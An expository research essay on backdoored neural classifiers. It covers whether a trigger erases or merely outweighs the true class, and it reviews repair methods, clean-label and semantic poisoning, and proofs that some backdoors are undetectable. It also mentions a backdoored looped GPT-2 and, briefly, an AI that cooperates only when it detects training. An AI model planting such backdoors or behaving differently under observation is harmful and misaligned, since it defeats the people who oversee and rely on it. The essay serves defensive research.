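When a picture of a turtle with a trigger patch is labeled "dog", it still shows a shell and flippers, and the network's first layers receive this evidence. Somewhere between the pixels and the output, the evidence stops controlling the label. How far it persists through the layers determines what a defender can recover from the network and how literally we should take the claim that the trigger overrides the content.

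### Outvoted, blocked or erased

The true class could lose in three ways:

- **Outvoted.** The last hidden layer still represents a turtle, and this still raises the score for "turtle", but the trigger raises the score for "dog" further.
- **Blocked.** Some hidden layer represents a turtle, but while the trigger is present, that representation has no effect on the scores.
- **Erased.** From some layer onward, the activations for a patched turtle are no different from those for a patched horse.

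In the additive toy classifier, the cat class still gets its points, but the backdoor's target class gets more. In the gated one, a layer before the gate still holds the cat's 6 points and a layer after it holds none, so whether the cat is blocked or erased depends on which layer we examine. Any claim that the class is missing therefore has to specify the layer. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, a later layer can't recover what an earlier one has lost.

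Experimenters have two ways to look. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that they train to read the true class from a layer's activations. An intervention removes the trigger's effect at one layer and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. For a patched turtle, the three possibilities predict the following:

| | Early probe | Late probe | Early intervention | Late intervention |
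|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | turtle | turtle | turtle | turtle |
| Blocked | turtle | turtle | turtle | turtle, if it also lifts the block |
| Erased | turtle | a guess | turtle | a guess |

Only the late layers can distinguish them. Early on, the trigger has not yet done whatever it does to the content.

### Correcting the distribution of activations

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) start from an observation about single neurons. When they added a BadNets patch to pictures, the activations of a neuron near the end of a backdoored network shifted noticeably. In a network trained on clean data, the same patch hardly moved them. They propose to reverse the shift in every neuron and leave the trained weights alone. Each activation z becomes

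$$h(z) = \max\Big\{\min\Big\{\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\ \omega\Big\},\ \nu\Big\}$$

where μ moves the distribution, σ stretches or shrinks it, and ω and ν cap it at the top and bottom. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, but 5 and 0.5 on triggered ones. Setting μ to 4.5 and σ to 0.5 gives the triggered pictures the clean distribution, so an activation of 5.5 becomes 2.

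This can magnify differences between pictures but can't create them. If the patch pushed a neuron to exactly 5 on every picture, no choice of μ and σ would make it respond differently to a turtle and a horse.

The defender doesn't know the real trigger, so Li and colleagues reverse-engineer one with methods such as Neural Cleanse and paste it onto clean pictures. They then choose the corrections that minimize the difference between the histograms of triggered and clean activations, summed over neurons and layers. In practice, they adjust the mean and standard deviation stored in every batch-normalization layer. These layers occur throughout the network and rescale activations. The adjustment changes fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves about 11 million weights unchanged. At test time, a picture goes through the corrected network only if the original network gives it the target label.

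The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for attacks with a single target label. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 90% and 93% before the correction.

| Trigger | Attack success after correction | Label recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1.0% | 88.6% |
| BadNets patch | 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Faint chessboard | 1.3% | 87.9% |
| WaNet | 0.4% | 85.3% |
| Corner squares, labels unchanged | 5.9% | 80.6% |
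| Blend | 12.8% | 62.5% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 1.6% | 33.6% |

For most triggers, the network classifies triggered pictures nearly as well as clean ones once the shift is removed. On a 100-class dataset, label recovery was between 52% and 65%, compared with 68–69% accuracy on clean pictures.

SIG is the exception. Measured by attack success, the correction works about as well on SIG's stripes as on the patch, but about 65% of the striped pictures get a label that is neither the target nor the true one. MCCI similarly removed ISSBA's target label on ImageNet without recovering most of the true labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, a competing repair method called MCR gave a more extreme result. On one attack, it reduced attack success to 0% and kept clean accuracy at 88%, but only 10% of triggered pictures got their true label. A repair can stop the network from answering "dog" even when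 no trace of the turtle remains, so only label recovery is evidence of whether the true class survived.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network, the probability of recovering a triggered input's true label rises steadily as the triggered activations get closer to the clean ones. The theorem assumes two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, and a trigger that moves inputs from one class towards the other. It supports the repair, but provides little evidence about whether the true class survives inside the network. With only two classes, every triggered input has the same true label, so a network could give that label to everything with a trigger and always be right, without any information about the individual picture.

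Their all-to-all attacks, where label recovery was 85–89%, have the same weakness, because the attacker's label already reveals the true one.

### Early corrections let the network start again

Removing the trigger patch from a turtle image corrects it at the earliest possible point, the pixels. This restores the original photograph, which the network classifies as a turtle. The result doesn't show that the true class survives the trigger inside the network, because the network never processed the trigger.

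Correcting the activations after the first layer is nearly the same experiment as cutting the patch out of the picture. It removes most of the patch's effect before later layers can respond to it, so they compute the class from almost clean activations. Without the correction, those layers might have erased the information about the turtle completely. If the network recovers the true class after an early correction, that supports the claim that the trigger caused the label "dog", but it doesn't show what the trigger did to the information about the turtle.

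This confound affects most of Li and colleagues' findings, because their corrections run from the first normalization layer through the last. The activations near the output may match the clean activations because the late corrections worked, or because the early corrections had already removed most of the trigger's effect.

### Subtracting the trigger's direction, layer by layer

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, correct one layer at a time, so their results can be sorted by depth. Write h_ℓ(x) for the activations of layer ℓ on picture x, and x′ for the same picture with the trigger. They take 100 pictures, with and without the trigger, and average the difference:

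$$\hat b_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i') - h_\ell(x_i)\big)$$

Then they subtract this direction from the activations of any triggered picture,

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell(x') - \alpha\,\hat b_\ell$$

usually with α = 1, and run the remaining layers. If the trigger shifts every picture's activations by about the same amount, the result should be close to the activations for the clean picture.

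"Causal Analysis of Backdoor Triggers in Neural Classifiers" tests seven attacks on an 18-layer residual network at five places: after the first convolution and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow. The table shows label recovery on CIFAR-10. Bpp reduces the number of colours in the picture, FTrojan adds its trigger in the frequency domain, and InputAware makes a new trigger for each picture. Blind is Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack.

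| Attack | No repair | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 79% | 92% |
| Blend | 0% | 93% | 90% | 79% | 68% | 51% | 94% |
| FTrojan | 0% | 94% | 93% | 76% | 55% | 39% | 94% |
| Blind | 0% | 74% | 76% | 76% | 69% | 4% | 80% |
| Bpp | 0% | 1% | 83% | 86% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| WaNet | 4% | 13% | 7% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 91% |
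| InputAware | 3% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 22% | 88% | 91% |

The block 4 column matters most for whether the true class survives, although a defender wants the highest number in each row. Few calculations remain after block 4, so the network has little opportunity to recompute the class. Blend and FTrojan are much weaker on this measure than their best results suggest. Their recovery is 93% or 94% after the first convolution, where it is close to removing the overlay from the picture, but falls to 51% and 39% by block 4.

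InputAware has the opposite profile and provides the best evidence that the true class survives. Subtracting the average shift recovers at most 9% of the true labels up to block 2 and 22% after block 3, presumably because different trigger patterns move the earlier activations in different directions. By block 4, all the patterns produce a similar shift, and subtracting the average recovers 88% of the true labels, close to the clean accuracy of 91%.

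This result also shows that a failed repair is weak evidence that the trigger erased the true class. The true class can't have been missing after block 1 and then present after block 4, so it must have been there throughout. The repair failed in the early blocks because the average direction described the trigger's effect there poorly.

Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest layer where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard content. This fits the results for Blend and FTrojan, where recovery declines steadily with depth. But recovery could also decline without any loss of content if the shift varies more from picture to picture in the later blocks.

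### What recovery at the last block implies

The toy classifiers show what the subtraction would do to each kind of trigger. Suppose the experimenter estimates the shift from equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. The cat photographs score 6 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", as before, and the dog photographs have the first two scores swapped. The table lists the scores for a triggered cat in the order cat, dog, ship, and its last row is for a gate that lets through a tenth of the content.

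| Trigger | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6, 2, 10 | 6, 2, 1 |
| Gated | 0, 0, 9 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Gated, with a tenth left | 0.6, 0.2, 9.1 | 4.2, 3.8, 1.0 |

With the additive trigger, the subtraction restores the cat's scores exactly. With the gated trigger, the triggered cat and the triggered dog start with identical scores, so both end up at the average of the clean pictures, which doesn't favour the right label for either. If a real trigger worked like the gated one, the repaired network would give every triggered picture the same label. Label recovery on CIFAR-10 would then be at most about 11%, or one in nine, because the target class is excluded.

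Six of the seven attacks are well above that figure at block 4, so their triggers don't completely erase the true class there. But the content may still be much weaker than normal. In the bottom row of the toy table, the trigger suppresses nine-tenths of the content's effect, and "cat" still wins after the subtraction. Recovery of 88% therefore shows that usable content remained, but not that it kept its full strength.

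Whether this content was blocked or outweighed by the target label depends on the layers after block 4. If only averaging and a linear layer follow, as in some versions of this network, the subtraction changes the scores of every picture by the same fixed amounts. The scores of a triggered cat and a triggered dog must then have already differed before the subtraction, but the target label still scored highest for both. A subtraction after block 3 is followed by another block of nonlinear layers, so it might restore the true class by preventing those layers from blocking it.

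Blind is the only attack that seems likely to erase the true class. Its label recovery falls from 69% after block 3 to 4% after block 4. In another experiment on this network, Ahlers and colleagues noticed that the average activations of clean pictures happen to produce the target label. If block 4 gave all triggered pictures nearly the same activations, the subtraction would move them all to that average, and nearly all would keep the target label. This would explain the 4% recovery rate, although a badly fitting direction could also produce it.

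The results after block 4 are similar on a deeper network with 34 layers, but weaker on German traffic signs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 34 layers | Traffic signs, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputAware | 88% | 89% | 84% |
| BadNets | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| Bpp | 67% | 59% | 34% |
| WaNet | 60% | 59% | 48% |
| Blend | 51% | 54% | 26% |
| FTrojan | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Blind | 4% | 2% | training failed |

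How much of the true class survives therefore seems to depend on both the attack and the data. FTrojan leaves enough to recover most labels on the deeper CIFAR-10 network but only one in ten on the traffic signs, where clean accuracy was 98%.

### When the trigger is unknown

All these figures come from an experimenter who has the trigger. For a defender who doesn't, Ahlers and colleagues estimate the direction from a stream of pictures that some detector has already flagged:

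$$\hat b_\ell = \lambda\,(\mu_\ell^{\text{trig}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\mu_\ell^{\text{trig}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{dam}})$$

The μ's are average activations for the flagged pictures, for 100 clean pictures, and for blurred copies of the flagged pictures with altered colours. Using the last average means assuming that these changes weaken the trigger more than the content. Both differences have equal weight.

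The estimate improves as pictures arrive. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, label recovery was between 4% and 29% for the first picture in the stream and between 64% and 86% for the tenth. This is useful to a defender, especially since each picture takes a few hundredths of a second or less. It provides less evidence about whether the true class survives, because the method tries the layers in order and stops at the first one where the subtraction changes the label. It therefore tends to correct early, where the network can still recompute the class.

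### Rebuilding the change in the last hidden layer

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work at the layer where survival would be easiest to test. They study the same difference that FIRE averages. For neuron i in layer ℓ, the trigger-activated change is

$$TAC_{\ell,i}(x) = f_{\ell,i}(x + \delta) - f_{\ell,i}(x)$$

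where δ is the trigger. A defender without the trigger can't compute this, so they look for a substitute in the last hidden layer. For each class k, they find the smallest single change s that would make the network assign class k to every clean picture in a reference set:

$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every picture } i \text{ and every } j \ne k$$

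Here x̂ᵢ is the last hidden layer's activations for picture i, and w_k is the list of weights from that layer to the score for class k. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class on every picture. Because the scores depend linearly on s, a standard solver can find the exact minimum.

The idea resembles Neural Cleanse's search for a small patch, but the search is over activations instead of pixels. The target class should need an unusually small change, because the backdoor has brought its boundary close to the other classes. This held for all six attacks on three datasets. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the change needed for the target class was 2.35 standard deviations below the mean, and the next smallest was 0.44 below.

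Iwahana and colleagues report that the substitute closely resembles the real change. But this resemblance can't show whether a trigger is additive or gated, because the smallest change tends to both raise the target's score and lower all the others. If the last hidden layer in the example of the cat and dog photographs holds just the three scores, the real additive trigger adds 9 to "ship" and changes nothing else. The smallest change that makes both pictures ships adds about 3.3 to "ship" and takes about 1.7 each from "cat" and "dog". The trigger would therefore look as if it suppressed the content, although the real trigger doesn't.

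To remove the backdoor, they fine-tune the network with two losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\text{softmax}(W^\top(\hat x_i + s) + b),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first keeps the network's labels for clean pictures correct. The second trains the network to give a clean picture its true label even after the change s moves the picture's activations towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from an average of 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%.

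We can't infer from these results whether the true class survived, because they cover attack success and accuracy but not label recovery. Even high label recovery wouldn't show that the class survived in the original network, since fine-tuning changes the weights, and the repaired network may represent the turtle in a triggered picture even if the original network erased it. The second loss is also based on the assumption that the true class survives, because it trains on activations from clean pictures, where that class is fully present, plus a constant.

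### Reading the true class and using it

A probe could help where the result of subtraction is ambiguous. For Blend, recovery of 51% after the last block might mean that about half the pictures have lost their true class, or that the average shift fits only about half of them. A probe trained on the activations of triggered pictures doesn't require the shift to be the same for every picture. If it predicted the true class correctly for 90% of them, the low recovery would be mostly due to the poor fit of the average shift.

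Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The last hidden layer might represent the turtle in a combination of neurons that the final weights ignore, or an earlier layer might represent it just before a gate that blocks it. A probe would find the turtle in both cases, even though that information wouldn't affect the output. Probes on early layers are especially unreliable evidence, because a good enough probe on the raw pixels would be another image classifier.

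To test whether the network still uses the true class, an experimenter would have to leave the trigger in place, replace the part of the activations that represents a turtle with the part that represents a horse, and see whether the scores for "turtle" and "horse" change. If they do, the true class still affects the scores, but the trigger gives the target label a higher one. If they don't, but the probe can still detect the true class, something is preventing that information from affecting the scores. As in other patching experiments, the effect of one component may depend on the state of the others.

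In one language model, the right answer can be read from hidden states while the output is wrong. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies models that feed a hidden state back into themselves several times before answering, instead of writing out intermediate steps. The experiment uses a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that takes three such steps to answer multiple-choice logic puzzles.

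Parekh examined each step with a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state to see which answer that state favours. With the trigger present, every step favoured the correct answer by a very large margin (log-odds between 37 and 43), but the model's final answer was wrong every time.

These hidden steps evidently still contain the true answer, and nothing in any single step appears to override it. Parekh infers that the wrong answer comes from the relationships between the steps. A simpler possibility is that the trigger affects the output without passing through the hidden steps, since the model can also draw on the question, which contains the trigger, when it produces its answer. Triggered and clean runs are almost identical through the first half of the network and diverge only in about its upper third, which gives this explanation some support.

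The hidden steps can also change while the output stays correct. In a model whose trigger worked only 63% of the time, all 200 triggered inputs produced visibly altered hidden steps, but the model still classified 74 of them correctly.

An ordinary image classifier has no second route of this kind, because the picture affects the scores only through the last hidden layer. If a probe found the turtle in that layer and the final weights responded to it, the turtle would have to affect the scores.

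## Whether a trigger can be told apart from a natural feature

Every test so far starts by dividing the picture into the trigger and the content features. This is easy when the trigger is a coloured square and the content is a turtle, but harder when the trigger is a car's colour or a hat that a cat might have been wearing anyway. If no attacker planted the cue, it is not obvious why it counts as a trigger rather than another feature the network has learned.

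### Triggers that belong to the scene

Semantic backdoors, such as the green cars in SODA's tests, use a natural feature as the trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used three such features in CIFAR-10: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The attacker doesn't need to alter the picture, even at test time, because any green car can act as the trigger. Semantic backdoors are still studied less than other kinds, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026).

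Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish a patch from a natural feature by whether the pictures containing it belong to the set of ordinary inputs. Adding a patch takes a picture outside that set, so the main task does not specify a label for it. A green car is an ordinary input, which the network must label "car" for the main task and "frog" for the backdoor task. The network can do well on both tasks only if green cars are rare.

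This makes override harder to define. The green paint is part of the car, so an experimenter can't peel it off like a sticker. She can repaint the car red or grey, but those are different experiments and might give different labels. Many frogs are green, so green may also count slightly towards "frog" in a network without a backdoor, and the attacker may not be responsible for the whole effect.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the neurons for "green" and "wheels" jointly contribute to "frog". If so, the car's colour acts with its shape instead of overriding it, and the wheels, a true feature of the car, help cause the wrong label. In a composite backdoor, the trigger is the presence of two specific objects together, each of which is ordinary content by itself.

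### Correct labels and content that is hard to learn

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried the simplest kind of clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, adding a corner patch only to pictures from the target class. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class (1,250 pictures), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network can already classify these pictures by natural features, such as a bird's wings and beak, so training does little to make it learn the patch.

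They therefore altered the pictures slightly before adding the patch, so that a person would still see a bird but a network would be less able to recognize it. One method used a generative network to blend the picture towards another class. The other added an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a separate classifier. With the perturbation, 75 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate above 50% on half the classes.

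The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes the trigger in this attack as "overriding the influence of features from the original image". Turner and colleagues' evidence for this is that the network's loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger but stayed high without it. This necessity test shows that the network relied on the trigger for these pictures. But the attacker had already spoiled the pictures' content, so the trigger may have had little to override.

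The perturbed pictures produced stronger attacks than the blended ones, which tended to be blurry. Turner and colleagues suggest that a blurry picture has few clear features, so the network can classify it with only a weak association between trigger and label. They suggest that a perturbed picture contains features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to give the target label despite those features. When they added random noise to the pictures instead, a little noise strengthened the attack but a lot ruined it, as this explanation predicts. How strongly a trigger overrides a picture's content therefore seems to depend on the content it competed with during training.

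The trigger's strength at test time also mattered. Some networks were trained with a faint patch and tested with both that patch and a fully visible one. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded nearly every time. So in many of these pictures, the content outweighed the faint trigger but not the visible one. An additive trigger would produce this result, but a gate that closes gradually would produce much the same one.

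When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training picture of the target class, the network misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. Every label in that training set was correct, and the trigger predicted the class perfectly. Someone who didn't know how the data was made might well take the trigger for a feature of the class.

### Cues that nobody planted

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker doesn't always need to poison the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Using ABS, Liu and colleagues found that adding antlers to other animals in CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to label them "deer". Pal and colleagues suspect that SCALE-UP's test flags some clean pictures as triggered because of spurious correlations.

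Adding the tennis ball could produce the full override pattern in a two-by-two test, changing both "dog" and "cat" to "tennis ball". Yet the new label isn't clearly wrong, because the picture now contains a tennis ball.

Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a backdoor that looks natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the labels. The resulting networks were biased towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture from another class.

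### Why a training set alone cannot settle the matter

They argue from such cases that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. Suppose a defender receives a training set in which many of the cats wear hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or a photographer may have liked cats in hats. If the pictures and labels are the same in both cases, an algorithm that sees only the training set must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. The confounder graph doesn't help, because the photographer can replace the attacker in it as the common cause of image and label.

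Statisticians who study poisoned data usually avoid this problem by assuming that the clean data follow a distribution of a known kind, such as a bell curve. Then they can look for outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such description exists for photographs. Existing defences therefore rest on other assumptions, and each can fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned examples form separate groups in the hidden layers | The attacker designs the attack to keep them mixed |
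| The trigger is small or has a known form | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
| The features needed for good accuracy occur in more examples than an attacker can poison | Many useful features are rare |

The argument is weakest for ordinary poisoning with wrong labels. A person who finds patched turtles labeled "dog" knows the labels are wrong because she knows what turtles look like. That knowledge is an assumption about the data in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, but a very safe one. It helps her much less in the hat example, where every label is correct.

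### The strongest feature in the data

Since a defender must assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as whether it contains cat ears. They measure a feature's strength by how much a network's output on pictures with that feature would change if the training set contained one more such picture.

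The output they use is the margin f(z; S′), where S′ is the training set and z is a labelled example. It is the network's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. (For a poisoned example, the label is the attacker's.) The average margin for networks trained on exactly k examples with the feature is

$$g_\phi(k) = E\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; S' \text{ contains } k \text{ examples with } \phi,\; z \notin S'\big]$$

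where z ranges over examples with the feature and S′ over random subsets of the data. The feature's strength at k is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If networks trained on 200 patched pictures have an average margin of 1.50 on patched pictures, and networks trained on 201 have an average of 1.52, the patch's strength at 200 is 0.02. Khaddaj and colleagues expect a rare dog breed to be a strong feature, because a few more pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on the breed, and they expect sky and grass to be weak features.

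They base the assumption on the attack's success. The margin on triggered pictures must be low with no poisoned examples in the training set and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would be a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. With so many networks, they could average the margins of those whose training sets happened to contain k poisoned examples. But that requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A defender doesn't know this, so they also fitted a linear approximation called a datamodel:

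$$E[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_z(i)$$

The weight w_z(i) estimates how much training on example i raises the classifier's margin on example z. A feature's strength is provably roughly the average weight that examples with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that the other examples have on them. If patched pictures have an average weight of 0.021 on one another and the other pictures have an average weight of 0.001 on them, the patch's strength is about 0.02.

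The defender can now look for the group of examples that support one another most. An exact search would take too long, so the method starts from random groups of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 examples, and swaps members as long as this increases the group's total support. It repeats this 1,000 times for each size and gives a high score to examples that often end up in the final groups. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the top-scoring 10% of the training set (20% in one experiment) and trained a new network on the rest.

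In eight experiments, the scores distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. The table shows the results after retraining. ISPL is an older defence based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after removal | Attack success with ISPL | Accuracy on triggered pictures after removal |
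|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (four experiments) | 50–99% | 0.8–2.3% | 0.6–0.8% | 83–85% |
| Correct labels, perturbed content (two) | 16–59% | 0.8–0.9% | 0.7% | 84–85% |
| Correct labels, ordinary content (two) | 26–51% | 3.4–3.6% | 10–26% | 84–85% |

The retrained networks classified triggered pictures about as well as clean ones. Assuming strength worked clearly better than ISPL only in the last row, where the attacker added the trigger to unperturbed pictures from the target class. ISPL did slightly better in the other six experiments.

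### When a successful trigger has no strength

Khaddaj and colleagues knew which examples were poisoned, so they also checked the assumption. In seven of the eight experiments, the estimated strength of the trigger at each example separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the other experiment, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set with wrong labels, the AUROC was 0.61.

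The attack in that experiment succeeded 96% of the time. Half the training set already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, no single poisoned example passes the but-for test when the others are enough to make the attack work. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The paper's justification shows that the margin must rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples, but not that the random subsets happen to contain that number.

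All eight experiments contained a planted trigger, and the method removes the top-scoring examples from any training set. On clean data, it might remove the pictures of a rare breed. The method can therefore suggest which examples were poisoned if an attack took place, but it can't show that one did.

### Changing the training set instead of the picture

Feature strength answers a different counterfactual question from the tests in earlier sections. When an experimenter removes a patch or overwrites a neuron, she keeps the trained weights fixed. Khaddaj and colleagues keep the picture fixed and ask what a network with a different training history would have made of it. For a patched turtle, the two questions fit into one table:

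| Training set | Turtle without the patch | Turtle with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | turtle | turtle |
| Many poisoned examples | turtle | dog |

Removing the patch compares the two cells in the bottom row. Strength measures the effect of a small step down the right-hand column, and Gu and colleagues' control with an unpoisoned network is the top cell of that column. Neither comparison can show whether the trigger overrides the turtle, because the turtle is the same in all four cells. A strong feature might outweigh the image's content or suppress it.

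Strength is also an average over thousands of networks, so it describes a training set and a training method, not the particular network someone has downloaded. A defender without the training data can't compute it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defender with only the network and some clean pictures faces a stricter limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their setting, someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change its label.

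They have one result for defenders who can only run the classifier and another for defenders who can read its weights:

- **Running the classifier.** If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the original and the backdoored version differ.
- **Reading the weights.** For two particular kinds of learning, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. The two kinds are random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems are hard for the former and that the planted clique problem (finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph) is hard for the latter.

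The signature result limits any test that starts from clean pictures, alters them and reads the labels. The other result limits tests that also use the weights, such as Neural Cleanse, ABS and SODA, but only for those two kinds of learning. Intervening on hidden neurons does not avoid this limit, because setting a neuron to a value and recomputing the output is also an efficient computation on the weights. Neither result shows that ordinary poisoning of a deep network produces an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would leave detectable traces.

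A defender may be able to disable a backdoor that she can't find. One method adds random noise to every input before classifying it. This requires a known limit on how much the trigger changes an input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

A defender who has both a triggered input and its clean original can do the necessity test immediately, by running both and seeing that the label differs. She may still be unable to do the sufficiency test. With the signature-based backdoor, even someone who can request triggered versions of inputs of her choice can't efficiently make a new one herself. The defender would know that this change caused this label, but she couldn't add the trigger to other pictures to find out whether it overrides their content.

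### Recognising a triggered input

Usually she has only the suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game, in which the trigger is one whole input and not a pattern added to many:

1. The attacker chooses which inputs are typical and an ordinary two-label classifier f.
2. Chance picks one of the typical inputs, x*, as the trigger.
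3. The attacker builds a second classifier f*, which gives x* the other label but differs from f on at most a share ε of typical inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

Step 2 is essential because, if the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored classifiers would be interchangeable and no defender could do better than guessing. This is close to the problem of the cats in hats. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid it by making an assumption about the trigger's strength, while Christiano and colleagues assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Either assumption may fail for a cue that nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their motivating example, an AI system that has learned to cooperate only when it detects that it is in training, since that example has no attacker who must work with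 a random trigger.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, her best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(VC \cdot \varepsilon)\big)$$

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

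The defender labels a random sample of typical inputs with the suspicious classifier, learns a new classifier from them, and uses it to label the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new classifiers label it differently from the suspicious one. The samples have to be small enough that they usually miss the inputs the attacker altered. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any. Like feature strength, this test is a counterfactual over training data, but it is used to decide whether to reject a single input.

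For a network with millions of weights, the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers, because the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. Green cars, which the attacker deliberately chose as a trigger, make up less than 0.1% of CIFAR-10, but even that is far too common for the guarantee to apply.

Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of classifiers. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which neural networks can imitate, efficient defenders can do essentially no better than guess. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. In the worst case, this result limits even tests that start from a triggered picture,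 such as adding noise, cutting out regions and patching activations. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but that a trained network could plausibly be obscure in a looser sense.

Another defence examines how the classifier reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input, and a backdoor for a rare input tends to need an unusually long series. If all inputs are equally likely, checking the length is enough, and it takes no longer than running the tree once. The same idea can fail for Boolean formulas. In one example, a formula has a backdoor for a single input, but on random inputs every gate receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looks for one gate in a rare state would find nothing, and methods that examine hidden neurons one at a time could miss a backdoor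 in the same way.

### What ordinary poisoning cannot hide

The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who only poison labels can't plant a trigger that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. To plant the backdoor, the attacker's training run has to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and get a detector that is just as accurate.

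The proof applies only when the trigger affects training through the labels alone. It does not contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker can also tamper with the random numbers used in training, or those of Christiano and colleagues, whose attacker chooses the classifier directly. The proof probably does not cover Turner and colleagues' attack either, because its labels are correct and the information about the trigger enters through the pictures.

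Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide labelled examples. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an ordinary BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 75 poisoned pictures, so a defender might need a similar number of triggered pictures, plus clean ones for comparison. Someone also has to decide which pictures count as triggered, because the same procedure would learn to detect tennis balls or green cars equally well.

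### Purpose, provenance and strength

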